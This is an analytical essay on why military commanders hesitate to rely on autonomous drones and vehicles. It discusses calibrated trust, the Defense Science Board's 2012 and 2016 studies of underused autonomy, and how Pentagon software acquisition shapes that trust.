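# Why commanders hesitate to trust autonomous military vehicles

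## What it means to trust an autonomous vehicle

A military autonomous vehicle is an aircraft, boat or ground vehicle whose software can carry out part of a mission without a person at the controls. Armed forces own many of them, but commanders, the officers who decide whether a system goes on a mission and answer for the result, often leave the software idle or watch it closely. In a typical case, a unit has to send a drone across ground where the enemy is jamming radio signals. The commander can let the drone find its own way with a camera and an onboard computer, or keep a person steering it and accept that the jamming may cut the link.

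*Confronting the Barriers to AI Diffusion in the U.S. Military* (Steckler, 2026), a study by a former US Army aviation officer, reports that a growing number of drones in Ukraine now trail a fibre-optic cable back to the pilot because jamming can block both satellite positioning and the pilot's signal. The cable avoids jamming and leaves a human in control. Software that navigated by itself would also avoid jamming, but a unit may prefer the cable either because its software is poor or because nobody trusts its good software. An outside observer would see the same preference in both cases, so some terms are needed to distinguish them.

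### What the software does

Autonomy is a system's ability to carry out a delegated function by itself, within limits that its designers and users set. *The Role of Autonomy in DoD Systems* (2012), a report by the US Defense Science Board, which advises the Secretary of Defense, similarly defines it as a capability that makes "a particular action" automatic or, within programmed boundaries, self-governing. Even when people call a whole vehicle autonomous, they are delegating particular functions to it. The autonomy software is the code that handles perception, planning and decisions, as distinct from the vehicle that carries it.

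Some of these functions are old and fairly simple. Software can handle take-off and landing. It can also follow a series of points entered by a person, repeatedly comparing the vehicle's estimated position with the next point and correcting the heading. If the radio goes silent for a set time, a return function can bring the vehicle back to base. Obstacle avoidance is harder because the software has to detect something that isn't in the plan and find a way around it in time. Coordination between vehicles usually depends on radio links that an enemy can jam. Target recognition is harder still. Steckler reports that image-recognition software copes reasonably well with set categories of military equipment, but telling a destroyed vehicle from a working one, or a combatant from a civilian, requires an understanding of context that fielded systems mostly lack.

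People can delegate some of these functions to a vehicle and keep others. A drone might land itself and follow its route while a person chooses every target. The Defense Science Board pointed out that the split can also change between phases of the same mission. Asking whether someone trusts a drone is therefore more useful if the question specifies what the drone would do and where.

### How much piloting vehicles still need

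Recent headlines suggest that machines have largely taken over in Ukraine. In February, *‘We don’t have infantry’* (Livingstone, 2026) reported that machines increasingly held the country's front line. In October, *How AI drones are influencing the course of the Ukraine war* (Kakissis, 2026) reported that both sides use AI-powered drones, and that President Zelenskyy had warned that AI could lead battlefield decisions as soon as next year. *Autonomy Without Control* (24 Kanal, 2026) reported that Robert Brovdi, who commands Ukraine's drone forces, has warned about losing control of military AI.

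Steckler, writing in August 2026, found that the vast majority of uncrewed systems in the war were far from autonomous. Every system still needed at least one pilot, Steckler reported, and many needed a crew. The most common type was the first-person-view drone, which a pilot steers through its onboard camera, and most of those were only as effective as the person flying them. Ukraine trained more than 50,000 drone pilots in 2025 and was still recruiting.

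When software does take over, it is often for the last stretch of the flight. The pilot selects a target, and if the link then breaks, the software keeps the drone heading towards it. One Ukrainian company sells a guidance module for about $300 per drone. Some units may have gone further. In a Radio Svoboda report whose headline translates as "Found it, hit it. Now without an operator", Martyshchenko quotes someone who says the AI can pick out a target from a kilometre away when the person cannot see it at all. This fits with Steckler's account if a person still launches the drone and sends it to the right area, but it suggests that the pilot's share of the flight is shrinking.

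Larger aircraft can carry better sensors and computers, and their human operators are moving from steering them to directing them. The US Air Force is developing drone wingmen, uncrewed combat aircraft that fly with crewed fighters, called Collaborative Combat Aircraft. Stassis (2026) reported in *US Air Force F-22 pilot controls unmanned FQ-44 in flight* that the pilot of an F-22 fighter gave one of them high-level directives in flight in October. The Air Force has not yet fielded any for operations. One obstacle is the pilot's limited attention. Trevithick (2026), in *Pilots ‘Risk Drowning In Data’ When Controlling Future CCA Drones*, quoted Lieutenant General Luke Cropsey, a senior acquisition officer, on the "massive cognitive load" that operators already face. Even without steering the drone, the pilot still has to absorb its sensor data and make the lethal decisions.

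### Reliability, trustworthiness, trust and reliance

Reliability is the probability that a system does what it should, for a stated time, under stated conditions. A reliability figure that omits any of these details means very little. If a ground vehicle completes 99 of every 100 one-kilometre legs on dry roads, and failures are independent, its chance of finishing a ten-kilometre route on dry roads is 0.99 to the tenth power, or about 90%. In mud the chance may be far lower, and the dry-road figure doesn't show how much lower.

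What a vehicle should do also depends on the mission. Steckler cites an estimate from the Center for Strategic and International Studies, a Washington think tank, that AI-assisted navigation raises the share of drones that reach their target from roughly 10–20% to around 70–80%, though the strikes remain imprecise. That is a huge improvement for a commander who needs drones to get through, but much less help to one who needs to hit a truck without hitting the house beside it.

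A system can also score highly and still be brittle, performing well in expected conditions but failing badly in unexpected ones. Steckler mentions a case in which US Marines fooled an AI surveillance camera by hiding in cardboard boxes and pretending to be trees. *Trusted Partners* (Konaev, Huang and Chahal, 2021) gave brittleness as one reason most military systems based on machine learning were not ready for operations at the time.

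Trustworthiness covers the properties that would justify trusting a system, whether or not anyone does. These include reliability, resistance to jamming, and a display that shows when something has gone wrong. For example, landing software with a thousand clean landings is trustworthy even if the pilots in its new squadron have never seen the records and have no reason to trust it.

*Trust in Automation* (Lee and See, 2004) gives the field's standard definition of trust, "the attitude that an agent will help achieve an individual's goals" when that individual is uncertain and vulnerable to harm. The person relying on the agent holds this attitude, and the agent can be a machine or another person. An officer would not need trust if the outcome were known in advance, and would need little if nothing could go badly wrong. A commander therefore needs almost no trust to send a drone along a route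 over an empty training range, but a great deal to send the same drone, with the same software, over a town.

Reliance is the act of letting the system do the task. Lee and See argue that beliefs about a system shape an attitude towards it, which shapes an intention, which leads to behaviour if circumstances allow. Trust is the attitude and reliance is the behaviour, so trust does not always determine reliance. An operator may trust a route-following function but still steer by hand because there is no time to set it up. An operator who has lost the radio link may depend on a return function they never trusted, because they have no other option.

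Many researchers define trust as a willingness to make oneself vulnerable, which is a step beyond an attitude. Israelsen (2017), in *I can assure you [...] that it's going to be all right*, for example, treats trust as an operator's willingness to rely on a ground vehicle when the mission is at stake, perhaps because the vehicle is carrying something valuable. *Trust Us* connects the two definitions by describing how a person weighs trust, as an attitude, against perceived risk, and the result is either a willingness to rely or a refusal.

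Lee and See's definition keeps expectation and risk separate, which seems to me a good reason to prefer it. Two commanders might both expect a drone to succeed nine times in ten, yet one sends it to photograph a bridge while the other refuses to send it, armed, near a hospital, because the risks differ. Anyone who attributes the refusal to a lack of trust will try to raise the second commander's opinion of the drone, which may already be correct.

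### Too much reliance and too little

Parasuraman and Riley (1997) defined the terms that researchers use for how people rely on automation, and for how they get it wrong. Use is an operator's voluntary decision to switch automation on or off. Misuse, or overreliance, is depending on a system more than its performance justifies. Disuse, or underuse, is leaving a system idle or duplicating its work when its performance would justify using it. Abuse is automating a function without due regard for the effects on the people who work with it, and is an error made by designers and managers. Military researchers soon adopted the terms misuse and disuse. In *A Framework of Automation Use*, written for the Army Research Laboratory, Dzindolet, Dawe and colleagues (2001) noted that operators often make both errors.

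Lee and See give civilian examples of each. The navigation system of the cruise ship Royal Majesty malfunctioned, the crew did not step in, and the ship drifted off course for 24 hours before running aground. In some paper mills, by contrast, operators rejected automated controllers and lost much of the benefit.

Among the causes of disuse, Parasuraman and Riley singled out false alarms, which designers often fail to weigh against how rare the real danger is. Suppose a vehicle's obstacle alarm catches 99% of real obstacles and sounds falsely on only 2% of clear stretches of road. If one stretch in a thousand has an obstacle, then 100,000 stretches will produce 99 true alarms and 1,998 false ones. Only about one alarm in 21 is real, so a driver might understandably start ignoring them despite the detector's high accuracy.

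The way to avoid both errors is calibrated trust, which is trust that matches how well the system performs in the situation at hand. Reliance should then follow performance, as in this table:

| | The person relies on the system | The person does not rely on it |
|---|---|---|
| **The system performs well in this situation** | Appropriate use: the drone navigates through jamming and arrives | Underuse: a pilot steers by hand, loses the link and loses the drone |
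| **The system performs badly in this situation** | Overreliance: the drone navigates by camera in thick smoke and gets lost | Appropriate refusal: the unit keeps a pilot in control or waits for the smoke to clear |

An autonomous vehicle's performance has to be judged against the alternative. A drone that gets through seven times in ten is a poor choice if a pilot with a clear link would get through nine times in ten, but a very good one if the pilot would get through only twice in ten. A single mission is also weak evidence of whether a system performs well, since even a good system fails sometimes. And the commander has to decide whether to rely on the system before knowing whether it performs well.

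An operator's trust in a vehicle can match its average performance but be wrong in every setting. Suppose a vehicle succeeds on 95% of runs on open roads and 55% of runs in forest, and its operator expects about 75% in both. Lee and See would call this poor resolution, meaning that large differences in capability produce only small differences in trust (here, none). The operator will tend to underuse the vehicle on the road and rely on it too much in the forest. Lee and See also describe functional specificity, the degree to which a person's trust distinguishes between a system's functions. An operator who watches a drone land flawlessly learns something about its landing software but very little about its target recognition.

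### What the developer, operator and commander can observe

Calibrating trust takes evidence, and the people involved have different pieces of it. Developers can inspect the code, the training data and their own test results, and they know best what they built the system to do. But they cannot foresee everything that soldiers and enemies will do with it.

The operator, who directs or supervises the vehicle during a mission, usually sees what it does only through a display, with little idea of why. In Israelsen's worked example, an uncrewed ground vehicle has to leave a road network while a pursuer hunts it, and sensors along the roads detect the pursuer only occasionally. The operator doesn't know in detail how the vehicle picks its route, but can question the system, give it information and switch it between an "aggressive" and a "conservative" setting. An accurate estimate of the vehicle's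 chance of escape would help the operator decide whether to approve its plan.

Konaev and colleagues describe a soldier driving a truck in a convoy where some of the other trucks have no driver. Above all, that soldier needs to know what the system will do if it meets an obstacle, such as whether the truck ahead will brake or swerve. Developers have to build in a way to ask that question and get an answer in ordinary language, which is much easier to do at the design stage than after delivery.

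A commander is often further from the vehicle than its operators are. The commander may see briefings, operators' reports, the outcomes of earlier missions and sometimes results from operational testing, in which ordinary military users try a system under realistic conditions before it enters service. The commander has to use this evidence to judge a mission that may not resemble any of the earlier missions or tests.

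Steckler describes one such decision, citing a defence official. In 2024, while the US Navy was fighting Houthi forces from Yemen, a warship's captain delayed installing an AI-based software update because of uncertainty about using it in combat. Steckler treats the delay as an example of how missing doctrine and training erode trust, but it could also have been a sound decision. We can't tell which cell of the table it belongs in without knowing how well the update worked and what the captain had seen of it.

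## The Defense Science Board's 2012 diagnosis

In 2012 the Defense Science Board, which has advised the Pentagon since 1956, tried to explain why people across the US military left working autonomy unused. The Board's *History of the DSB* describes how it gives each question to a task force of members and outside experts, who brief officials and write a report with recommendations. The War Department (2026), as the Pentagon now calls itself, has since announced the Board's merger with another advisory board.

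The Pentagon's acquisition chief commissioned the study in March 2010, asking which technologies were ready, where the services had missed chances to use them, and what new weaknesses heavy reliance on autonomy might create. The task force was also to look for "systemic barriers" to using autonomy, including "failures of imagination". The request assumed that the services should use more of it.

Robin Murphy of Texas A&M University and James Shields of the Charles Stark Draper Laboratory led the group. Its other members included academics, retired senior officers and employees of arms manufacturers such as Lockheed Martin and Northrop Grumman. They gathered evidence until October 2011, after a decade of war in Afghanistan and eight years in Iraq. By their count, the US military had increased its deployed uncrewed systems from 54 in 2001 to nearly 8,000.

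### Proven functions that the services underused

The task force concluded that the services were underusing functions that already worked. It named automatic take-off and landing, waypoint navigation, path planning and automatic return to base after a loss of radio contact. The services also used these functions inconsistently, so one type of drone might land itself while a pilot landed another by hand.

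The Defense Science Board's most concrete example was the small drones that soldiers carry. Each drone usually needed two operators, one to fly it and one to watch the raw video. The Board argued that existing software on an ordinary laptop could let a soldier tell the drone to search an area for a certain kind of object. The software would work out a flight path from the terrain and the camera's field of view, and alert the soldier when it detected something. One person could then run several drones part-time.

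The task force used "proven" rather loosely. The Army already had drones in service that landed themselves, but other functions on the list, such as detecting faults and planning for contingencies, had been proven only in laboratories and research settings. A commander could reasonably accept the landing software and decline the rest.

Predator landings also show how hard it is to infer distrust from underuse. The Predator was a large armed surveillance drone that Air Force pilots landed by hand. GCN (2009) reported Pentagon figures showing that the Air Force had acquired 195 Predators since 1994 and lost 65 of them in serious accidents. Officials attributed 36% of the losses to human error, and 15% of the accidents, or about ten, happened during landing. John Young, the Pentagon's departing acquisition chief, complained that the Air Force had left automatic landing out of its Predator budget,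 according to Air & Space Forces Magazine.

Another item in Air & Space Forces Magazine defended the Air Force, arguing that no automatic landing system was available for the Predator and that the one on the larger Global Hawk was too heavy. The Air Force had also reduced accidents by moving the crews who landed the aircraft closer to the war, because commands from the United States arrived with a delay.

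If that defence is right, Predator pilots had no landing software, so they couldn't have been refusing to use it. The Board's complaint covered functions that nobody had bought or fitted as well as those that operators left idle, and a service may decline to buy something because of its cost or weight. Distrust can still affect the budget. The task force suspected that few senior officers championed uncrewed systems because they had little experience of them and so saw too much risk. But we learn much more about trust when an operator switches off a function that is aboard than when a service doesn't buy it.

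### What the accident rates show

The Defense Science Board also stated that accident rates for most uncrewed systems had become similar to those of crewed aircraft, but it gave no figures. The Air Force Safety Center's *Safety at center of growing RPA requirement* (RPA stands for remotely piloted aircraft) reports 13 serious flight accidents in fiscal year 2011, or 3.83 per 100,000 flight hours. An analyst at the center said that two newer drones, the Reaper and the Global Hawk, had lower cumulative accident rates than the F-16 fighter.

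The comparison depends partly on which years of the F-16's history one picks. In *RPAs meet mission goals safe and on time*, the U.S. Air Force compared its drones with the F-16 in the fighter's early years, when its rate peaked at 3.68. The service acknowledged that comparisons with the rest of the fleet were difficult.

Even so, a commander who refused drones in 2012 because of frequent crashes was probably relying on outdated information. But the lower crash rate did not show that the drones' autonomy software deserved trust, because remote pilots flew many of these aircraft and crash rates also depend on engines, weather and maintenance. The Board attributed part of the improvement to sense-and-avoid technology, which detects other aircraft and steers clear of them, but elsewhere in the same report it called obstacle avoidance for aircraft a continuing challenge. The Air Force's analyst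 credited pilot training and changes to the airframe.

The task force also warned that most experience with drones had come from airspace that no enemy could contest. A commander can learn very little from accident rates there about how a drone will behave when someone is jamming it.

### From urgent deployment to distrust

The Board's explanation begins with the wars, in which troops needed protection from roadside bombs and aircraft that could watch a place for longer than a pilot can stay in a cockpit. The Pentagon therefore sent prototypes. According to the Board, no uncrewed autonomous system had formally completed operational testing before it reached the field. Spare parts were often unavailable, and nobody had properly worked out how units should use the machines. Troops had little time or equipment for exercises beforehand, so they often first learned to use the machines in combat.

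They then found uses that the designers had not planned, most importantly arming the Predator. A crew could now watch a person for hours and strike from the same aircraft, without losing time handing the target to someone else. The task force admired this improvisation and called the result essentially revolutionary.

Designers had built many of the vehicles as remotely operated demonstrators and had given little thought to which decisions a computer could take over. These systems tended to fail when put to new uses, so units added people to work around the limits. The Air Force eventually said that staffing its uncrewed aircraft was its most critical personnel problem.

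Poor interfaces made the work harder still. Designers had largely moved the cockpit crew's jobs to the ground, at the other end of a radio link, which often produced cumbersome controls. They had also put too little effort into showing people whether the system was pursuing the mission's priorities. The task force argued that operators and commanders do not trust the system without that confirmation.

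Distrust then helps keep the extra people in place. Suppose a drone can monitor its own engine and raise an alert when something is wrong. If nobody trusts the alert, the unit still needs someone to watch the engine readings, even though it has paid for software to do that. The drone also has to keep sending those readings over a link that may already be short of capacity.

These problems affect commanders, operators and developers differently. A commander has to decide where to use autonomy in a mission without a good understanding of the trade-offs, and then manage any side effects. For instance, letting drones replan their own routes might free several pilots but also send a drone into airspace that another unit is using. The operator has to work with the machine minute by minute, using controls that may not have been designed with that collaboration in mind. The developer has to write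 software within a purchasing system built around vehicles.

The Board summed up commanders' and operators' difficulties as a lack of trust that autonomous functions will work as intended "in all situations". No system can meet that standard, and calibrated trust doesn't require it. A commander deciding whether to let a drone land itself, for example, needs to know whether it can land safely on that runway in the current crosswind.

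### Why the task force rejected levels of autonomy

Pentagon offices had spent a good deal of time and money defining "levels of autonomy", scales that run from full human control to a computer that decides almost everything. The Defense Science Board traced most of them to early work for NASA by Thomas Sheridan, who wanted a vocabulary for describing how a person and a machine were sharing work at a given moment. Later users instead assigned a whole vehicle to one level and treated the next level up as the next thing to build.

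The task force thought that levels of autonomy misdescribed what vehicles do. People delegate some functions to a drone and keep others, so it can be at several levels at once. They also change which functions they delegate during a mission.

The ladder could also lead to bad designs. A team trying to reach the next level has a reason to add computer functions, even if those functions do not help the crew. Functions that are not on the ladder, such as showing the operator what the machine is about to do, get less attention. People then have to make up for the missing functions, and the system handles unexpected events badly.

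The Board's other objection was that thinking in levels encourages commanders to see autonomy as a "black box", a component that is installed and then takes decisions away from humans. Each higher level then looks like a loss of control, which the Board thought fostered an "us versus the computer" attitude. It wanted commanders to think about delegation instead. It argued that no system is fully autonomous, just as no soldier is, because both act within limits that someone else has set.

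The comparison with soldiers is useful for showing that a commander can delegate a task without giving up authority over it. But it is limited, because an officer can ask a soldier to explain the plan and can usually tell from the answer whether the soldier has understood it. The task force itself listed making a robot's actions and reasons visible as an open research problem. A commander who trusts a sergeant more than a drone may be responding to this difference.

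The task force's case against levels of autonomy is strongest where people use them to plan development or to describe a whole vehicle. Levels are hard to avoid as rough shorthand. The report itself describes space systems as ranging "from limited to full autonomy" and discusses how testing must change as the level of autonomy increases. The task force also blamed levels for brittle designs, but it did not compare programmes that used them with programmes that didn't.

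### Three views of a design

The Defense Science Board proposed that designers look at a system in three ways instead of using levels of autonomy. The first is by rank, or "cognitive echelon". A vehicle operator handles movement, sensors and communications, a section leader plans and coordinates several vehicles, and a mission commander assesses the wider situation and prepares for contingencies. A computer could take over or share work at any of these ranks, though most existing autonomy helped the vehicle operator.

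Designers should also consider each phase of the mission. Software can help to plan the route and take off, then navigate and watch for changes that make the plan obsolete, and later bring the vehicle home and sort the data. Most effort had gone into the uneventful middle phase, when the vehicle follows a plan that is still valid.

The remaining view covers trade-offs. The task force compared autonomy to air in a balloon: more of it expands what a system can do, but five neglected trade-offs can burst the balloon. It called them fitness, plans, impact, perspectives and responsibility, and drew several of its examples from the Predator. (Its opening definitions of impact and perspectives appear to have changed places. The explanations below follow its table and fuller discussion.)

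### The five trade-offs and the Predator

*Fitness* is the balance between doing expected missions very well and coping with unexpected ones. An algorithm can be optimal only for situations its designers have modelled, and tuning it closely to those situations may make it more brittle in others. Users worsen the problem by planning to use all of any new capacity, leaving nothing in reserve.

Planners had expected to need 20 drone orbits, or continuous patrols, for reconnaissance and finding targets. Demand rose to 85, with a wider set of sensor tasks. The Defense Science Board reported that it was not uncommon for 170 people to support a single patrol. If every patrol needed that many, 20 would take 3,400 people and 85 would take 14,450.

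*Plans* is the balance between efficiency and thoroughness. A planner saves computing time by assuming that the world is as expected, but that assumption can prevent it from detecting changes. The task force gave no Predator figures for this balance. In a hypothetical case, a drone searching the road ahead of a convoy might keep searching that road after the convoy turns off. To avoid this, the software would need to represent the purpose of the search and keep checking the plan against it.

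*Impact* concerns whether to concentrate decisions in one place or distribute them. For instance, a stealthy drone may have to make more decisions itself. Distributing decisions takes effort to coordinate, and people may leave a capability unused because that effort is too great or because they mistrust distributed control without good reason. They may also trust the vehicles too much and be unpleasantly surprised.

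The Board's description of Air Force operations contains an example of this trade-off, though the Board again gave no Predator figures for it. Crews in the United States flew aircraft overseas by satellite and could switch from one war to another as the weather or the mission changed. This used crews efficiently but made the aircraft depend on the satellite link.

*Perspectives* is the balance between a close view and a wide one. A camera zoomed in on a doorway misses the rest of the street, while one that records the whole town produces more footage than anyone can watch. Growth in the Predator drone's data required 30% more analysts, yet only 5% of the data it collected reached soldiers on foot.

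*Responsibility* covers the balance between immediate and longer-term goals, and who looks after each. A crew busy landing the aircraft safely has less attention for the purpose of the mission. The task force estimated that automatic take-off and landing could save 30% of the Predator's operating costs. The warning signs here include failures that investigators attributed to human error, and units that push risk or blame onto one another.

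These figures are good evidence that the Predator was expensive to run and awkward to get information from, but weaker evidence that more autonomy in the aircraft would have solved the problem. About a third of the people supporting Air Force drones were processing sensor data, and landing software would not have replaced any of them. The task force warned against this mistake. It used the term "Substitution Myth" for the belief that a machine can replace a person without changing everyone else's work.

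The framework improves on a simple appeal for more trust because it lists both mistrust and over-trust as warning signs. Either can come from a design that hides what the machine is doing. The Board made a similar point about friendly-fire deaths, citing research on the Patriot air-defence missile as an example of how more autonomous systems can fail in new ways.

### What the Board added in 2016

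The Defense Science Board's *Summer Study on Autonomy* (2016) came from a different group, which finished gathering information in August 2015. It found that the vast majority of the military's robots and uncrewed vehicles were still remotely operated and that progress towards autonomy had been slow. It also listed six barriers to trust, which it treated as central to the problem.

Several of these barriers come from how the machine works. It may use different sensors from its human teammates and process information very differently, so the two can reach different conclusions about what is in front of them. It may also lack awareness of its own condition or surroundings. A drone that cannot detect ice on its wing, or false satellite-positioning signals, may continue as normal when it should stop.

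Another barrier is that people may be unable to observe what the machine is doing, predict what it will do next, redirect it in time or work out afterwards why it acted as it did. These abilities are separate. For example, a recorder can help an investigator explain a crash afterwards without helping the operator prevent it.

An operator and a machine may also be working toward different goals without the operator realising it. The Defense Science Board pointed to airliner accidents in the 1990s, in which a crew might try to land while the flight computer tried to abandon the landing and climb away. Each action made sense given its goal. Clumsy interfaces, another barrier the board listed, make such a mismatch harder to resolve when time is short.

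The remaining barrier is learning. A system that changes with experience can come to behave differently than it did in testing, so an operator who knows last year's version may misjudge the current one. In 2012 the task force mostly welcomed machine learning as a way to make vehicles more robust and adaptable. By 2016 the Board saw that adaptability as a reason people might withhold trust. It suggested, among other things, giving human teammates a record of the system's training, much as an officer can learn about a new soldier from a service history.

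The later study also put more weight on trustworthiness. It warned that people would misapply autonomous systems if they trusted them too little or too much, and said people should be able to tell during a mission whether a machine was still operating within its competence. If they can't tell, a commander's hesitation is a reasonable response to a shortcoming in the machine.

The definition of autonomy had also narrowed by 2016. In 2012 it covered any function that people delegated to a machine. In 2016 a system had to put together and choose between courses of action for itself, and one that followed fixed rules without deviation was merely automated. By that stricter definition, several of the functions that the 2012 task force found underused, such as flying a preset route or returning to base when the radio fails, would often not count as autonomy. The 2012 finding is therefore mainly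 evidence of reluctance to use fairly simple automation. It does not establish that commanders have the same reasons for hesitating over software that chooses its own plan, or that they are equally wrong to hesitate.

### How well the evidence supports the diagnosis

The 2012 task force relied on briefings, site visits and existing studies. Its briefers came largely from service headquarters, research organisations and manufacturers with products to sell, including Boeing and General Atomics. One briefing came from Creech Air Force Base, the hub of the Air Force's drone operations. People in these positions know a great deal about programmes and technology, but they are less well placed to know why a particular operator switched off a particular function.

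The task force also didn't measure trust. Doing so would have meant asking operators how well they expected a function to perform, recording when they used it, and comparing both with its actual performance. The research the Defense Science Board called for included ways to measure users' trust and affordable methods of finding out in what situations people used autonomous functions in the field. Without such data, the task force could make a good case that the services were missing opportunities, but it couldn't show how much of the underuse came from distrust.

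The report is also inconsistent about whether distrust is a separate problem or a name for other problems. The co-chairs' covering letter lists operators' lack of trust as one barrier alongside rushed deployment, poor support and poor training. The executive summary uses lack of trust as a name for the commander's and operator's difficulties as a whole. If distrust is a separate cause, persuading people might help even if nothing else changes. But if it is only a name for bad interfaces and unclear trade-offs, persuasion would leave those problems in place and could make matters worse by encouraging people to rely on a flawed system.

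The Board's treatment of misperception shows the same tension. It reported that some military leaders heard the word "autonomy" and pictured computers taking uncontrolled action, and that this was limiting adoption in some cases. It also reported that many current designs were brittle, which had severely held back the benefits of autonomy. Both may well be true of different functions or different people. Refusing a reliable landing system because of a film about killer robots is a mistake, but an officer is probably right to refuse a brittle system for a mission its designers never considered. The task force didn't estimate how common each case was, so we can't tell from its report how much of the hesitation was irrational.

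The causal account is still plausible. Briefers could reliably describe rushed deployment, improvised uses and extra staff, and soldiers who first encountered a new machine in combat would be unlikely to trust it straight away. The account is weakest in its claim that these conditions led to distrust and that distrust led to underuse.

### Whether people still supervise every system

The Defense Science Board tried to calm the fear of uncontrolled machines by assuring commanders that human operators supervise all autonomous systems "at some level". How reassuring this is depends on what counts as supervision, which could mean that a person chose the mission and set the limits beforehand, or that a person is watching and can step in.

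The claim is almost certainly true in the weaker sense, since somebody has to build the machine, set its limits and send it out, but it was doubtful in the stronger sense even in 2012. The task force recommended wider use of automatic return to base, which takes over when the operator has lost contact. It also described covert surveillance missions in which a vehicle might work independently for days or weeks before returning with its data.

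Four months after the report appeared, the Pentagon issued Directive 3000.09, its policy on autonomy in weapons. As the Defense Science Board explained in 2016, the directive distinguished three classes of weapons: those that engage only targets a person has selected, those that select targets while a person supervises and can intervene, and those that, once activated, can select and engage targets without human intervention. The policy did not ban the third class, but it required a more rigorous review before anyone developed such weapons, and appropriate human judgement over the use of force.

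A policy can define a category of weapon that nobody has fielded. But the cheap guidance modules in use in Ukraine already cast doubt on the Board's assurance. A person decides to attack, so there is supervision at some level, but the module takes over when the link breaks, and nobody can then call the drone back if a child runs into the road beside the target. A commander can worry about that without misunderstanding autonomy.

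## From buying vehicles to buying software

The Defense Science Board traced some of the trouble with autonomy to how the Pentagon bought it. Officials ran their programmes as if they were buying vehicles, although a vehicle's autonomy depends mostly on software. As a result, operators often got software that was slow to improve.

### How a vehicle-centred programme works

A military programme usually starts with requirements. For a surveillance drone, these might cover how far it must fly, how long it must stay up and what cameras it must carry. The service then hires a prime contractor, the company responsible for the whole system, including the parts it buys from others. Officials hold milestone reviews to decide whether the design is ready for the next stage. In a vehicle-centred programme, they mostly ask about hardware, such as whether the airframe has passed its stress tests and whether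 the factory can build it.

This makes sense for anything that is expensive to change later. If a drone's wing is too short, the programme needs to find out before the factory has made 200 drones. Software is cheaper to change after delivery, but only if its designers gave it a structure that allows for changes. The Defense Science Board complained that hardware milestones don't check for that structure, so programmes often overlook it.

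The requirements had the same bias, partly because few people in the services championed autonomy. Engineers building the early remotely operated demonstrators put most of their effort into the aircraft and some into the control station. They often left the autonomy software until last, assuming they could add it once the vehicle existed.

### Why faults stay in the field

By 2012 most of the Pentagon's uncrewed systems ran on code owned by contractors, according to the Defense Science Board, and their control stations were often closed too. Outsiders can't change the code in a closed system and have no published description of how to connect their own software to it. A laboratory that wrote a better route planner might have no way to install it on any of the Army's drones.

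Suppose a drone's software mistakes a two-second radio dropout for a lost link and turns for home in the middle of a search. An operator reports the fault. The programme office agrees that it needs fixing but has no rights to the code, so it has to go back to the original contractor, negotiate a price and wait for a place in the company's schedule. Meanwhile, every drone of that type has the fault, so operators switch the return function off and tell their replacements to do the same. By the time the correction arrives, a unit may not have used the function for a year and may have no plans to start using it again.

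The operators in this example have good reason to distrust the function only until it is corrected. They can also do little about the fault themselves. The Defense Science Board noted that a weakness in an autonomous system may call for new code, whereas a human crew's weaknesses can call for new tactics.

It's hard to say how often this happened. The task force wrote that dependence on the original developer often slowed improvements, but it didn't report how long corrections took or compare closed systems with open ones. It explained how purchasing could cause distrust but didn't show how much distrust resulted.

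### The remedy the Board proposed

The Defense Science Board wanted the services to buy autonomy software through a separate programme. The government would own the software package and publish its interfaces, the exact descriptions of the messages that pass between the software and the vehicle. For example, the software might send a command to fly to a certain position at a certain height, and the vehicle might send back its speed and remaining fuel. The government would then give the package to the vehicle's manufacturer to install, as it might supply a radio.

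After that, any company, laboratory or government agency could modify the software without going back to its original developer. In the radio dropout example, the programme office could give the code to whichever competent team was free. That team might lengthen the timer from two to 20 seconds and send the new version for testing.

Where a programme still bought everything under one contract, the task force recommended that the government at least get full ownership of the autonomy software, with the source code and enough documentation for someone else to upgrade it. For vehicles already in service, it suggested negotiating with manufacturers to buy these rights. It expected tight budgets to keep those vehicles in use for a long time, so it also asked each service to start at least one open software project, preferably on a vehicle it already had.

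Some offices were already doing this. The Naval Undersea Warfare Center owned and controlled a code base for underwater vehicles and paid companies to develop it. Another Navy organisation had built a control unit that could run several types of vehicle and accept software from other developers. The Defense Science Board wanted to expand such efforts, though it gave no evidence that operators trusted these vehicles more than others.

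A government office that owns the code also takes on work that a contractor would otherwise do. It needs people who can judge proposed changes, which is one reason to take seriously the task force's call for more software and AI engineers in government. Giving more developers access to the code may also give attackers more ways in. The task force recognised that cyber security is important but said it lacked the resources to examine it thoroughly.

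### Why the software still depends on the vehicle

The Defense Science Board's advice can look inconsistent because the board wanted to separate autonomy software from the vehicle, yet criticised programmes for assuming that they could add autonomy later without considering sensors, processing power and communications.

Stopping distance illustrates the criticism. Suppose a ground vehicle is travelling at 10 metres per second and can brake at 4 metres per second squared. Once the brakes are on, it needs 12.5 metres to stop. If its computer takes half a second to recognise a ditch, the vehicle travels another 5 metres before braking, so it needs 17.5 metres in total. If the same software runs on a weaker computer and takes two seconds, the total is 32.5 metres. With a sensor that can detect a ditch from 25 metres away, the vehicle stops in time with the first computer but drives into the ditch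 with the second.

The services can follow both pieces of advice if they buy the vehicle and the software under separate contracts but coordinate the designs. The task force called its proposal a "software-first program strategy". The software team would work out early what the vehicle has to sense and how fast it has to compute, and the manufacturer would build to those needs. In the ditch example, the interface specification would have to include the sensor's range and the computer's speed as well as the message format.

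This is harder with a vehicle already in service, because its sensors were chosen years ago. Better software might let an old drone plan its own search pattern, but it won't help the drone avoid a power line that its cameras can't detect. The task force's preference for starting with existing vehicles therefore suited simple functions such as route planning much better than obstacle avoidance.

### How the idea became policy

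The Board returned to software in 2018 with *Design and Acquisition of Software for Defense Systems*. It recommended continuous iterative development, in which a team releases a small working version, gets feedback from users and repeats the process. The Defense Innovation Board is a separate advisory panel with many members from technology companies and universities. Its 2019 report, *Software Is Never Done*, argued more broadly that speed is the most important measure of a software programme, because a team that can release a correction quickly can also respond quickly to a new threat.

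In 2020 the Pentagon created a software acquisition pathway, a set of purchasing rules that replaces hardware milestones with frequent releases. A programme on this pathway must show that its software is fit for operational use within a year of first committing development money, then deliver new capabilities at least once a year. Users regularly assess whether the results were worthwhile. In March 2025 Defense Secretary Pete Hegseth made the pathway the preferred route for software in weapons. That November he announced a wider overhaul of purchasing, which put related programmes under officials called portfolio acquisition executives.

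These reforms mainly speed up purchasing. A programme can release software every month while one company still controls the code, with no published interface. The contract determines whether anyone else can correct a fault.

### How drone wingmen separate the aircraft from the "AI pilot"

The US Air Force has largely separated buying its drone wingmen from buying the software that directs them. It chooses the aircraft and the software in separate competitions, an approach it calls "software sold separately". It plans to buy more than 150 of the aircraft by the end of the decade and eventually about 1,000. The price is secret, but Mehta and Marrow (2026), in *Air Force picks General Atomics, Anduril to build first CCA drone wingmen*, put it at under $30 million each, roughly a third of the cost of an F-35 fighter.

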